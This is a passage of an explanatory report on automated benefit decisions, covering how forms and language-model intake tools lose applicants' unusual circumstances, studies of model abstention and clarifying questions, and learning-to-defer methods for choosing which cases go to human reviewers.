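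A 2023 summary from Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) reports that when the Department for Work and Pensions changes a Universal Credit award, the new monthly statement replaces the old one. The claimant cannot compare the two to see what changed, and the account shows a payment history that differs from what was actually paid. CPAG recommends keeping both versions. It also says that the letters the department uploads for some decisions often do not give enough reasons for a claimant to judge whether the decision is right.

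### Appeals through the same channel

Claimants who spot a mistake have to report it. Most contact with Universal Credit goes through the journal, a message page in the claimant's online account. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision must ask for a mandatory reconsideration, in which the department looks at its own decision again, before they can go to a tribunal.

A claimant can ask for a reconsideration in the journal, but only by ordinary message because there is no button for it, and CPAG found cases in which officials had blocked such requests. The department also freezes the journal when it refuses a claim or ends an award, so the people with the most to lose have to phone, send a letter or make a new claim. The notices do not mention that a claimant can ask for a reconsideration more than a month after the decision, so someone who takes five weeks to find out what went wrong may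 assume it is too late. CPAG proposed adding a dedicated request function and waiting at least a month before freezing the journal.

The journal could be a good way for applicants to report that the form does not fit them, because it accepts ordinary language and is attached to the claim. But it lacks a legal consequence like the one in the German Fiscal Code, which requires the agency to involve an official when someone makes an entry in the right place.

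South Africa went further in closing off other routes. Its Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about $23) to people with no other means of support. That is little more than half the national statistics office's minimum for food. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how regulations in April 2022 restricted applications to the internet and made the automated result definitive in many cases. The system compared applicants with government databases and checked their bank accounts for income.

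One test was whether any money had come into the account. But a deposit can be a loan, or money the applicant is holding for someone else. The record showed the deposit correctly but had no place to explain it. Applicants could appeal only online, so people without reliable internet access faced the same obstacle when appealing as when applying.

The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. About 16 million people received the grant at first, but in 2022 5.6 million did, less than a third of the target group. The fall does not show how many refusals were wrong, because the 2022 regulations changed several things at once.

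The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and to social security. Gaffley reads the judgment to mean that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but that the state must monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

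## Language models that read the applicant's own account

A free-text box or a journal message helps an applicant only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Staff have little time for this, but a language model can process a letter, a call transcript or a free-text box in seconds. The software can then receive facts that do not fit the form, but whether they affect the decision depends on what the agency has the model do with the text.

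Suppose the Danish pensioner whose wife had moved to a nursing home had written to his pension office: "My wife and I have been married for 46 years. She is disabled and lives in a nursing home now. I pay for her laundry and for a taxi home on Sundays." The form allowed three entries for marital status: single, married and living together, or separated. The office could have a model enter the closest of the three. It could add "none of these" to the list. Or it could keep the letter and have the model list the facts that fit no field.

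### Entering the nearest value

A model that has to choose one of the three options might well enter "separated", because the couple live at different addresses. The record would then look the same as that of a man whose marriage had ended, and an official reading it would have no reason to open the letter. If the pensioner had filled in the form himself, he might have stopped at the question and phoned the office.

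Developers often build this forced choice into the software. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a system that turns hospital discharge summaries into structured records. It accepts a record only if there is at least one reason for admission and every reason comes from a list of 47. This keeps out misspelt and made-up categories, but a patient admitted for an unlisted reason can be recorded only under one of the 47.

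The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool of this kind for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health or disability limits their work. People who apply online describe their condition in a free-text box, and software matches the description to the department's own list of conditions. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, the official transparency record published in February 2025, explains that the department considered a drop-down menu instead but rejected it because claimants who could not find their condition might panic and think they were not entitled. The software still has to match each description to a condition on the list.

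The matching relies on a small language model that converts each phrase into 384 numbers and writes no text. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software compares the claimant's phrase with every entry on the list and returns the code of the closest one, which another automated system uses to register the claim. Some entry is always the closest, even if it is a poor match, and the transparency record doesn't mention a minimum similarity or a "no match" result.

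An official then reviews every claim, which includes checking the code against the medical evidence. The department trains staff not to simply accept the software's result. According to DWP's *Medical condition*, a note on the benefit's statistics, the recorded condition does not decide whether someone qualifies. A wrong code is therefore much less serious than a wrongful refusal, though it could mislead an official who reads the code before the evidence.

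Until the department switched to the language model, the tool compared spellings and got only 35% of conditions right. It turned "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure" and a torn rotator cuff, a shoulder injury, into "termination of pregnancy". The new model got 87% right in a test on 360 conditions that claimants had entered, and the department later reported a monthly average of 91.4%. The record also gives a total of more than 780,000 cases for the tool, but that count starts in July 2020 and includes cases handled by the old version. Lianne Anderton, a delivery lead at the department, gave the old version's total as 735,000 in a slide presentation, so only about 45,000 cases can have gone through the language model.

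It is also unclear what counts as a correct match when the list has no true match. Anderton, for example, counts "complex PTSD" matched to "post-traumatic stress disorder" and "chronic fatigue" matched to "fatigue" as correct. These are sensible choices from the list, but the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases treats complex PTSD as a separate diagnosis, and the claimant's record no longer shows the difference. Requiring a minimum similarity would probably not help, because the two PTSD terms are so alike. It would catch only descriptions that resemble nothing on the list.

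If every unlisted condition gets the code of the most similar listed condition, nobody can count the unlisted ones, so gaps in the list stay hidden, whatever the effect on individual claims. The department's statistics already have a category for claimants with no diagnosis code, so returning no code would not be new.

### Adding "none of these"

With a fourth option on the list, the model could decline to call the pensioner separated, and his case could go to an official. This works only if models choose that option when none of the others fits. Researchers usually test this by deleting the right answer from multiple-choice questions.

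Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions that originally had ten options each. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid and that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option in 11.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7%. Ignorance explains little of this, since the rates were almost as high (10.2% and 19.4%) on questions that the same model had answered correctly three times out of three when the right option was there. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option in 14.4% of the mathematics questions but in 46.5% of 340 questions on mixed subjects, although that set differed in other ways too.

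On questions it could otherwise solve, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 23.5% of the time when the researchers mentioned only the penalty in the instruction, and 12.8% of the time when they also said there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Results also vary widely between models. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), eleven models were given questions whose correct option had been deleted and were told they could answer "none". Depending on the model, they still gave another answer to between 12% and 97.5% of the questions.

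*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) reports a test that is closer to what an intake system does. The test covers three decision models, which return a probability for each item on a list instead of writing text. When every item was wrong and the models had no option to reject them all, their average confidence in the chosen item was between 49% and 87%, so a rule that refers only low-confidence cases to a person would miss many of these cases. Munot then added "none of the above" to lists with no correct item.

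| What the list contained | How often the three models chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|
| Software tools picked at random for a user's request | 93% to 98% |
| Text passages picked at random for a question | 100% |
| Passages that came with the question but did not answer it | 79% to 88% |
| Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, for cases in which no listed article was violated | 7% to 37% |

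The models handled the option well when the items were plainly irrelevant but badly when they were plausible. Benefit forms mostly present plausible items, such as "separated" for a man who lives apart from his wife. But the human rights cases are harder than most forms, because deciding that no article was violated takes legal judgement as well as reading.

Frequent abstention is not evidence of good judgement either. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 questions about Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. They asked each question in two versions, one with the right answer on the list and one with a wrong answer in its place, and repeated both versions three times. With the right answer available, the models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only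 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models.

The most cautious model, ChatGPT Astra, went from 63% to about 74%. Suppose it referred 63% of the applications that fit an option to staff, and 74% of those that did not. If 20 of 1,000 applications fitted no option, it would refer about 632, and only 15 of those, or 2.3%, would be misfits. Staff would find 2% by picking applications at random. Reading a letter is easier than answering questions about Arctic science, so the real figures should be better, but an agency has to measure both rates to know.

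One reason for these failures is that a model may change its answer to fit the listed options. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that older models recalculated until their result matched one of the listed numbers, when the right choice was "something else". This happened in about 29% of one model's multiple-choice answers and 14% of another's. More reasoning does not necessarily help. According to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), models trained to reason at length were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered, than versions of the same models without that training.

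Even a model that always used "None of these" correctly would lose part of the pensioner's letter, because that option only answers questions on the form, and the form has no question about paying for a wife's laundry and taxis.

### Asking the applicant

Sometimes the letter leaves out the fact that matters. The pensioner did not write whether he and his wife intended to stay married, which his municipality later wanted him to confirm. A caseworker would ask about this, whereas language models can ask but rarely do by default.

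Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from real requests to a commercial AI assistant. One version left the user's goal unclear, and another also removed most of the details. A simulated user knew the full request but revealed a missing item only if the model asked about it. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in at most 10.8% of the incomplete requests. The researchers also tried to change the behaviour of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, and the table shows how often it asked.

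| | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask more questions, but about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. The model learned to tell these cases apart only through training. Instructions are easier to add, however. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of a language-model adviser for people applying for food assistance in Indiana, relied on a prompt that told the model to ask clarifying questions and to send people to agency staff if the advice could significantly affect them.

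Zhang and colleagues' figures are probably a best case, because their simulated user always cooperated, while a real claimant may give an incomplete answer or none.

Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that something is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous. When simply asked to answer, they requested clarification in about 5% of cases at most, and even less often when the researchers supplied background documents. An agency that sends a model the letter together with the claimant's file may likewise get fewer requests for clarification. It could instead use a separate step to ask the model only whether anything is missing, but many of the tested models also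 labelled clear questions as ambiguous.

Language models also find it easier to recognize that information is missing than to identify what they need. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models mistook an incomplete logic puzzle for a complete one only 0.6% of the time, but had trouble identifying which facts they needed. They often did better when they spread their questions over several turns instead of asking them all at once. The puzzles had a fixed set of possible facts, whereas a case that does not fit the form may depend on a fact that nobody thought to list.

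### Keeping the letter

The pension office could also leave the letter in the file and reverse the order of work, so that the model first writes down what the letter contains and software then tries to place each fact in a field. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) uses this order to sort the risks that American companies describe in their annual reports. A language model extracts each risk in free text, software finds the category with the closest meaning, and a language model then judges whether the match is good. Another program uses the poor matches to find categories that need rewriting.

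The last check should reject "separated" for the man whose letter says he has been married for 46 years. The official would receive the letter with a record that leaves the marital status field open and notes that he is still married, that his wife is in a nursing home, and that he pays for her laundry and taxis.

The system doesn't have to know in advance which exceptions exist, but it does have to judge which facts are relevant. Letters contain many facts that no form asks about, and an official with 40 cases will not read a list of 15 leftover facts for each. If the model keeps only the facts that seem relevant to the rule, it may drop an unusual one that matters. The taxi fares might be irrelevant to a pension, or they might help to prove that the couple still run one household.

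Models also add facts that are not in the text. *LLM StructCore* (2026) describes a test in which models fill in a 134-item form from clinical notes, and lists unsupported entries among the typical failures. A partial defence is to require an exact quotation for every entry, which software can look up in the original. The discharge-summary system had a field for such evidence, but it also accepted paraphrases, which are harder to check. Even when a quotation matches the original, it may not support the entry. If the pensioner had written "we have been separated by her illness", the model could have quoted him accurately in support of the wrong entry.

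*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a voice system, in use in health care, that fills in a form from a phone conversation and marks a field as not filled if it has no value for it. That is better than a guess, but as with a blank box on a paper form, an official cannot tell whether the caller's answer matched no permitted value or nobody asked the question.

### Benefit and immigration rules

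Some systems have the model assess eligibility as well as fill in the record. The best models can now do this well when given the rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave models eligibility rules with exceptions and alternative routes, including the English-language requirement for becoming a British citizen. Every frontier model tested on that requirement got all the cases right. An agency processing millions of claims has a reason to prefer a smaller, cheaper model, but GPT-5-nano, one such model, got only 48.8% right, no better than guessing yes or no at random.

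Those tests cover exceptions that somebody has written down. The same is true of BeNYfits, a benchmark from *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) that deliberately concentrates on objective, documented requirements. In it, a model questions a simulated user in as few turns as possible and then decides which public benefits the person qualifies for. A model could do very well and still never ask about a circumstance that the requirements do not mention.

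In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for mental health support workers, a language model extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings from the client's account, and fixed formulas use them to work out eligibility for benefits. This avoids relying on the model's knowledge of benefit rules, which may be out of date, and makes the calculation easy to check. But the formulas use only a fixed set of facts, as a form does, so a client's unusual circumstance is ignored unless a formula includes it. The assistant also suggests follow-up questions, which may help the support worker notice such a circumstance.

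*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) concluded that models' answers to factual questions depend on how the user writes. It included 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits, to test whether models were more likely to tell some groups than others that they qualified. To guard against bias in the medical matching tool, DWP withholds claimants' names, addresses and genders from the model, but the model still receives their wording, including any misspellings, slang or phrases translated from another language.

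There is less evidence on languages other than English. The tests by Munot and by Zhang and colleagues used only English text, and DWP's record gives a single accuracy figure without breaking down the 360 test conditions by how well the claimants wrote English.

### What agencies already run

Little public information is available about the systems in use. Counsel reported that a register kept by the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, listed nine automated tools in welfare administration in September 2025 and rated six as having low transparency.

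DWP has at least two other tools that process claimants' own words. One flags Universal Credit journal messages that may be urgent, so that case managers see them sooner. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the department considered large language models for this but does not currently use them. The other tool, described in Anderton's slides, does use them. It reads about 22,000 letters a day, some handwritten, to find vulnerable claimants and report what people are writing about. Both tools share the useful half of the third design, because they direct attention to the original text instead of replacing it with a code. But they look for urgency and vulnerability, so they might miss a calm letter about a nursing home.

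The medical matching tool is the best documented of the three, but even its evidence does not cover misfit cases. The department has not published how many claims had a condition with no true match on the list, or how often officials correct or miss a wrong code. The 360 test conditions came from a few hours of logging, which the department keeps brief because the free text can contain sensitive information. It planned to log for a few more days after the new model went live so that staff could check a sample of real matches. When it published the record, it had not yet done so because operational staff seemed content with the tool's accuracy.

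## Learning to defer: which cases should go to a person

Software can pick an unusual fact out of a letter, and some forms let applicants ask for an official. The agency still has to choose which cases its staff will examine. Chow's rule refers the cases in which the model's prediction is least certain. It applies the same penalty to every review, so it ignores differences in how well a reviewer handles different kinds of case.

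Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method they called learning to defer, which also takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. One of their examples is a model that detects skin cancer and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the model should decide these cases despite its low confidence. It should more readily pass on cases of illnesses the doctor knows well.

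### The objective and the best rule

A deferral system has a classifier, which proposes a decision, and a rejector, which either accepts that decision or sends the case to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss of the whole system as an average over all cases. Each case adds one of two amounts:

- the cost of the classifier's mistake, if the system keeps the case
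- the cost of the person's mistake plus the cost of the review, if the system passes the case on

Suppose every mistake costs 1 and every review costs *c*. For applicants with a given record, let *m* be the chance that the classifier's best answer is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right. Keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − *m*, and passing it on has an expected cost of 1 − *h* + *c*. Passing it on is cheaper when

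*m* < *h* − *c*.

The total is an average, so choosing the option that adds less to it for each record gives the lowest total possible for any rule that uses only the record. If the person is always right, *h* is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's.

The person may know things that are not in the record, for example from a phone call with the claimant. The rule accounts for this only through *h*, the person's average accuracy on everyone with the same record. It can reflect that officials do well with a certain type of applicant, but it can't identify an applicant of that type whose circumstances are unusual.

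### Training on past human decisions

To learn the rule, a system needs the record, the person's decision and the right answer for each past case. The obvious method is to train one model to predict the answer and another to predict whether the person will get it right, then compare the two.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training a simple classifier separately from the rejector, the model that decides which cases go to a person, can fail. In their example, the person gets every case in the larger of two groups right, partly by using information the classifier lacks. The classifier can only draw a straight line between yes and no, which works for the smaller group but not for the larger one. When trained separately, it has to fit both groups with one line and probably fits neither. Training it together with the rejector allows it to fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

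Training the two together is difficult because the system's loss jumps whenever a decision flips, and models learn by following gradual changes. Engineers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's version adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. The model gives every item on the list a share, and the shares add up to 1. For each past case, the loss is

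−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "defer"),

where the second term counts only if the person was right. The system then chooses the item with the largest share.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss gives the best rule. At the minimum, the share for each answer is the probability that it is right divided by 1 + *h*, where *h* is the person's accuracy, and the share for "defer" is *h* divided by 1 + *h*. Suppose a refusal has a 90% chance of being right, an award has a 10% chance, and the person is right 95% of the time. The shares are then 0.46 for refusing, 0.05 for awarding and 0.49 for deferring, so the system defers, which is correct because 95% is more than 90%.

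An agency often has only its officials' past decisions to train on. If it treats these as the right answers, the officials will appear never to make a mistake, and the method reduces to Chow's rule applied to a model that predicts what officials usually do.

Madras and colleagues had difficulty obtaining real decisions, so they simulated the human decision-maker with a second model that received one extra fact. In one dataset on whether American defendants reoffend, that fact was whether the defendant later reoffended violently. No judge could know this in advance, and it gives away the answer for some defendants. The simulated decision-maker was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for a model without the extra fact.

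In another test, the researchers reversed 30% of the simulated person's decisions about defendants younger than average. This made the person less accurate overall than the model, but the best combined systems were more accurate than either, because they sent the person more cases with older defendants and fewer with younger ones.

A system that learns when to defer may keep cases away from officials who are unfair to a particular group. Madras and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it could reduce mistakes for that group. But if an applicant from the group has a circumstance that only a conversation would reveal, the applicant also loses the chance to explain it.

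### Impossible probabilities and weaker models

Mozannar and Sontag's loss can rank the options correctly and still give bad estimates of the person's accuracy. If the model gives "defer" a share *s*, the estimated accuracy is *s*/(1 − *s*). A share of 0.49 gives about 96%, but nothing in training keeps the share below one half, and a share of 0.6 gives an impossible 150%. An agency needs a valid probability to weigh the benefit of a review against its cost.

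Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, trace this problem and several others to the design in which answers and reviewers compete for the same shares. A correction from 2022 scores each answer and each reviewer separately with a yes-or-no question. This keeps the estimates between 0% and 100%, but it treats the possible answers as unrelated even though exactly one of them is right.

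The original loss can also produce a worse classifier when there are several reviewers, a problem known as underfitting. The loss adds a term for every reviewer who was right, so a case that all ten reviewers got right counts 11 times as much in training as one they all got wrong. Adding reviewers also shrinks the shares. With ten reviewers who are each right 95% of the time, the share for refusing in the example falls from 0.46 to 0.086, and each reviewer's share is 0.090. Each reviewer's share is still correctly higher than the share for refusing, but a small error in training could reverse the order.

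Another method from 2026 gives credit to only one correct reviewer per case. Montreuil and colleagues show that this lowers the scores of the other reviewers who were right, so the system can stop choosing a specialist in a rare kind of case. An agency that depends on such a specialist for its most unusual applications would then lose that expertise.

Their solution gives each reviewer a probability of being right that is separate from the classifier's probabilities, which add up to 1. The system then compares the highest classifier probability with the highest reviewer probability. On a standard set of clothing pictures, their solution did better than the original loss in all 36 matched comparisons. The other tests used synthetic data and similar benchmarks.

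The guarantee that the original loss leads to the best rule also assumes a model flexible enough to learn anything. With a more limited model, training can miss a perfect combination of classifier and rejector even when one exists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the losses from 2020 and 2022 have this weakness with a single reviewer and that later versions for several reviewers inherited it. The paper aims to provide losses without it.

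### The 1,000 identical records again

None of these corrections would help the 1,000 applicants with identical records, of whom 20 are entitled to the benefit. The classifier refuses them all and is right 98% of the time. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time is less accurate, so the best rule sends this reviewer none of the cases. If the reviewer is wrong only 1% of the time and reviews cost nothing, the rule sends all 1,000, which is 50 reviews for each of the 20 entitled people.

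Suppose, however, that a review costs £60 and a wrong decision of either kind costs £5,000. The better reviewer lowers the chance of a mistake from 2% to 1%, which saves an average of £50 per case, so the rule would send no cases for review.

Now suppose the agency also has a flag, which might come from a box on the form or from a language model that reads applicants' letters. It marks 12 of the 20 applicants who are entitled and 29 of the 980 who are not. Refusing all 41 flagged applicants would be wrong 29% of the time, so the rule sends them to either reviewer, even at £60 each. Only 8 of the 959 applicants without a flag are entitled, so refusing them all would be wrong 0.8% of the time. Even the better reviewer has a higher error rate than that, so the rule sends none of them for review.

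The table leaves out the cost of reviews and uses one accuracy rate per reviewer for all cases, though flagged cases may well be harder.

| Reviewer | Flag | Cases sent to the reviewer | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 5% of the time | No | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong 1% of the time | No | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong 5% of the time | Yes | 41 | About 10 |
| Wrong 1% of the time | Yes | 41 | About 8 |

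With the flag, staff do 41 reviews to reach 12 people, or about 3.4 reviews per person, and the other 8 people are still wrongly refused. The weaker reviewer leaves about as many mistakes after 41 reviews as the better one leaves after 1,000.

The rule was already the best possible one for the original records, so the improvement came from new information, not better training. An agency with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from asking applicants another question than from improving how it selects cases.

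The flag has to be fairly precise to be useful. If it marked the same 12 people and 300 others, fewer than 4% of the flagged applicants would be entitled, and the rule would again send no cases to the reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time.

### Testing whether people know more than the record

Before an agency pays for reviews, it can test whether its officials use any information that isn't in the record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* describes such a test, ExpertTest, which pairs past cases with identical records, swaps the two human decisions in a pair, and checks whether the number of mistakes goes up or down. If the officials knew nothing beyond the record, swapping should reduce mistakes as often as it increases them.

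The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Each patient's record consisted of the nine facts used in the standard risk score. The researchers counted a decision to admit as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or had to come back after an early discharge.

In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair increased the number of mistakes in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2. The other 956 swaps made no difference because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the doctors had known only the nine facts in the score, each of the 44 swaps that made a difference would have been equally likely to increase or reduce mistakes, and the chance of a result this favourable to the doctors would be less than one in ten billion. They may, for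 example, have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

Even so, the doctors were right only 55% of the time, because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission. Admitting everyone with a score of 2 or more would have been right 60% of the time and would have missed only slightly more patients who needed care than the doctors did.

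Identical records are rare when each record has many fields. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead use groups of cases within which no model of a chosen kind can predict differences in outcome much better than chance. In each group, they fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the person's judgement. If the judgement is unrelated to the outcome, the formula gives it no weight.

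The method was tested on chest X-rays, where radiologists were less accurate than the models on average. Human judgement could still improve the prediction of a collapsed lung for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. It was also useful in cases where several models agreed, which a rule based on the models' uncertainty might never send to a person.

Both methods require the right answer for every past case, including refusals, and lenders and benefit agencies rarely have it. The ExpertTest researchers also caution that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. A benefit agency could use the results of full re-examinations as the right answers, but the test would show only whether officials had used extra information, not what it was.

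### Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants

So far, a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant have counted the same. Many people would think it worse to refuse someone the money they need for rent than to pay someone who narrowly fails to qualify. An agency that weights the two mistakes differently may also need to change which cases it sends to its staff.

Suppose the reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time examines all 1,000 applicants. The reviewer recognises 18 of the 20 who are entitled but also recommends awarding the benefit to 48 who are not, making 50 mistakes in total. A recommendation to award raises the chance that the applicant is entitled from 2% to 27%, since 18 of the 66 such recommendations are right. The applicant is still probably not entitled. If both kinds of mistake count the same, the agency should therefore refuse even when the reviewer recommends an award, so the review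 does not improve its decisions.

If a wrongful refusal counts five times as much as a wrongful grant, it is better to make an award whenever the chance of entitlement is above one in six. The reviewer's recommendation now changes the decision. Counting each wrongful grant as one unit of loss, refusing everyone produces 20 wrongful refusals, a loss of 100 units. Following the reviewer produces 2 wrongful refusals and 48 wrongful grants, a loss of 58 units. Reviewing all 1,000 cases therefore saves 42 units, so it is worthwhile if each review costs less than 0.042 units.

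In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected gain from the cases in which that person's opinion would change the decision. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. For each radiologist, they used the majority opinion of the other four as the right answer.

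The researchers compared how much a radiologist's opinion improved the prediction with how much it improved the decision. When a missed disease and a false alarm counted equally, the two improvements were positively correlated in all 25 combinations, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, the average correlation was close to zero. When a false alarm counted five times as much, the radiologist's opinion had any estimated value in only 7 of the 25 combinations, and it would have made no difference in 97% of the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

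Officials may know a great deal that is not in the record, but if the rules set a very high threshold for an award, that knowledge may rarely be enough to meet it. This limits what an agency can conclude from ExpertTest.

Shah and colleagues also used their measure to decide which X-rays a radiologist should review. When the radiologist could review only 10% of the images and both kinds of mistake counted equally, their method raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for choosing the images closest to the threshold, 4.6 for choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information, and 3.9 for choosing at random. When a missed disease counted five times as much, choosing the images closest to the threshold was much simpler than their method and worked almost as well.

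Somebody has to choose the ratio between the two mistakes, and an engineer who leaves it at one to one is also choosing, perhaps without asking anyone. Shah and colleagues warn that if the ratio is wrong or disputed, the system will send too few cases from some groups to a person. They recommend checking which groups lose reviews.

### Queues, tired reviewers and new staff

Whether to send a case to a person also depends on how many cases are already waiting, and the method of Saketos and colleagues takes this into account. It sets a fee for each review, a charge for each period a case waits, and a penalty for each wrong answer the system gives on its own. The system passes a case on if the expected penalty is greater than the fee plus the charge for the extra waiting the case will cause.

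Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.05 and each period of waiting 0.01, and that staff finish a case every two periods on average. If no more applications arrive, a new case with *b* others ahead of it waits about 2(*b* + 1) periods. With no cases waiting, the penalty for referring a case is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, so the system refers any case it has more than a 7% chance of getting wrong. With 20 cases waiting, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.42 = 0.47, so the system refers a case only if its chance of being wrong is above 47%.

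In tests on medical exam questions, when the experts couldn't keep up, a system that took account of the queue of questions waiting for them did much better than one that ignored it. The two systems did equally well when the experts could keep up.

Under this rule, an agency could treat two applicants with the same record differently because one applied in a busy week. If the usual answer is a refusal, a backlog would also lead to more automatic refusals. The agency could limit this by raising the penalty for a wrongful refusal, but the queue would then grow and other applicants would wait longer for their money.

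Reviewers also become less accurate when they are tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. If a benefits reviewer's error rate rose from 1% to 3% over the morning, the best rule would send the reviewer the 1,000 identical records at nine o'clock and stop sending them before noon.

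Mou and colleagues' system estimates a person's current reliability from their recent results. It was consistently more accurate than a system that ignored changes over time, although the experts were simulated, some with patterns of decline taken from real people who had labelled images. The system gets a result only for cases it passed to the person, and only when somebody checks the person's decision. Mou and colleagues also tested late, wrong and missing feedback. But a benefit agency may not learn that an official was wrong until an appeal months later, which is too late to detect that the official was tired that day.

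New staff have no record of decisions from which to estimate their accuracy. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) train a model to predict which cases a new reviewer will get right from a small number of past decisions, only 20 in the most extreme test. As more decisions became available, the system soon performed almost as well as one that had every reviewer's decision on every case. All ten reviewers were simulated, and in most tests each one was always right about eight of ten kinds of image and always wrong about the other two. Real caseworkers are much less regular, so 20 decisions would be a weaker guide to their accuracy.

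### Choosing what the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees only the record can't identify the 20 people who are entitled, so the agency has to decide what other information to give reviewers as well as which cases to send them. Getting a medical report or phoning the applicant costs money and may not help.

In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) study when to give the person deciding a case extra information on a limited budget. They define the value of the information as how much it lowers that person's chance of being wrong. The best policy is to rank cases by this value and provide the information from the top down until the budget runs out or the value reaches zero. Because the same person can't decide a case for the first time both with and without the information, the researchers gave each case to at least two people, one with it and one without.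 An agency could do the same with a sample of its cases.

In experiments on benchmark data, providing information selectively led to better decisions than always or never providing it. The researchers also ran two studies with human participants, in which the information was a model's prediction. Participants who saw predictions only in cases the system chose did as well as or better than those who chose for themselves, depending on the task. The researchers suspect that people are less likely to follow a prediction they did not ask for.

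The choice of reviewer and the choice of information also affect each other. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes both choices together. For each combination, it adds the expected cost of a mistake, the reviewer's fee and the price of the information, and picks the cheapest. The table applies this method to one of the 1,000 applicants, using invented figures of £5,000 for a wrong decision, £20 for a caseworker, £60 for a specialist and £30 for a phone call.

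| Who decides | Information | Chance of a mistake | Fees | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Record | 2% | £0 | £100 |
| Caseworker | Record | 2% | £20 | £120 |
| Specialist | Record | 2% | £60 | £160 |
| Caseworker | Record and phone call | 0.5% | £50 | £75 |
| Specialist | Record and phone call | 0.4% | £90 | £110 |

An agency that compared software and staff using only the record would conclude that nobody should review the case. Once the phone call is included in the comparison, the caseworker is the cheapest option, and the specialist's slightly better accuracy is not worth the extra fee.

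Training such a system by multiplying a loss for the choice of reviewer by a loss for the choice of information can make it pick the wrong reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer's true loss is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first reviewer without the information. One common version of the combined training loss scores each reviewer by twice the square root of the product of their two true losses, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It chooses the second reviewer because the first has a high loss on an option that nobody would have used. The paper proposes a training loss that avoids this error, but it assumes that each reviewer always gives the same answer to the same input, which is more realistic for a program than for a person.

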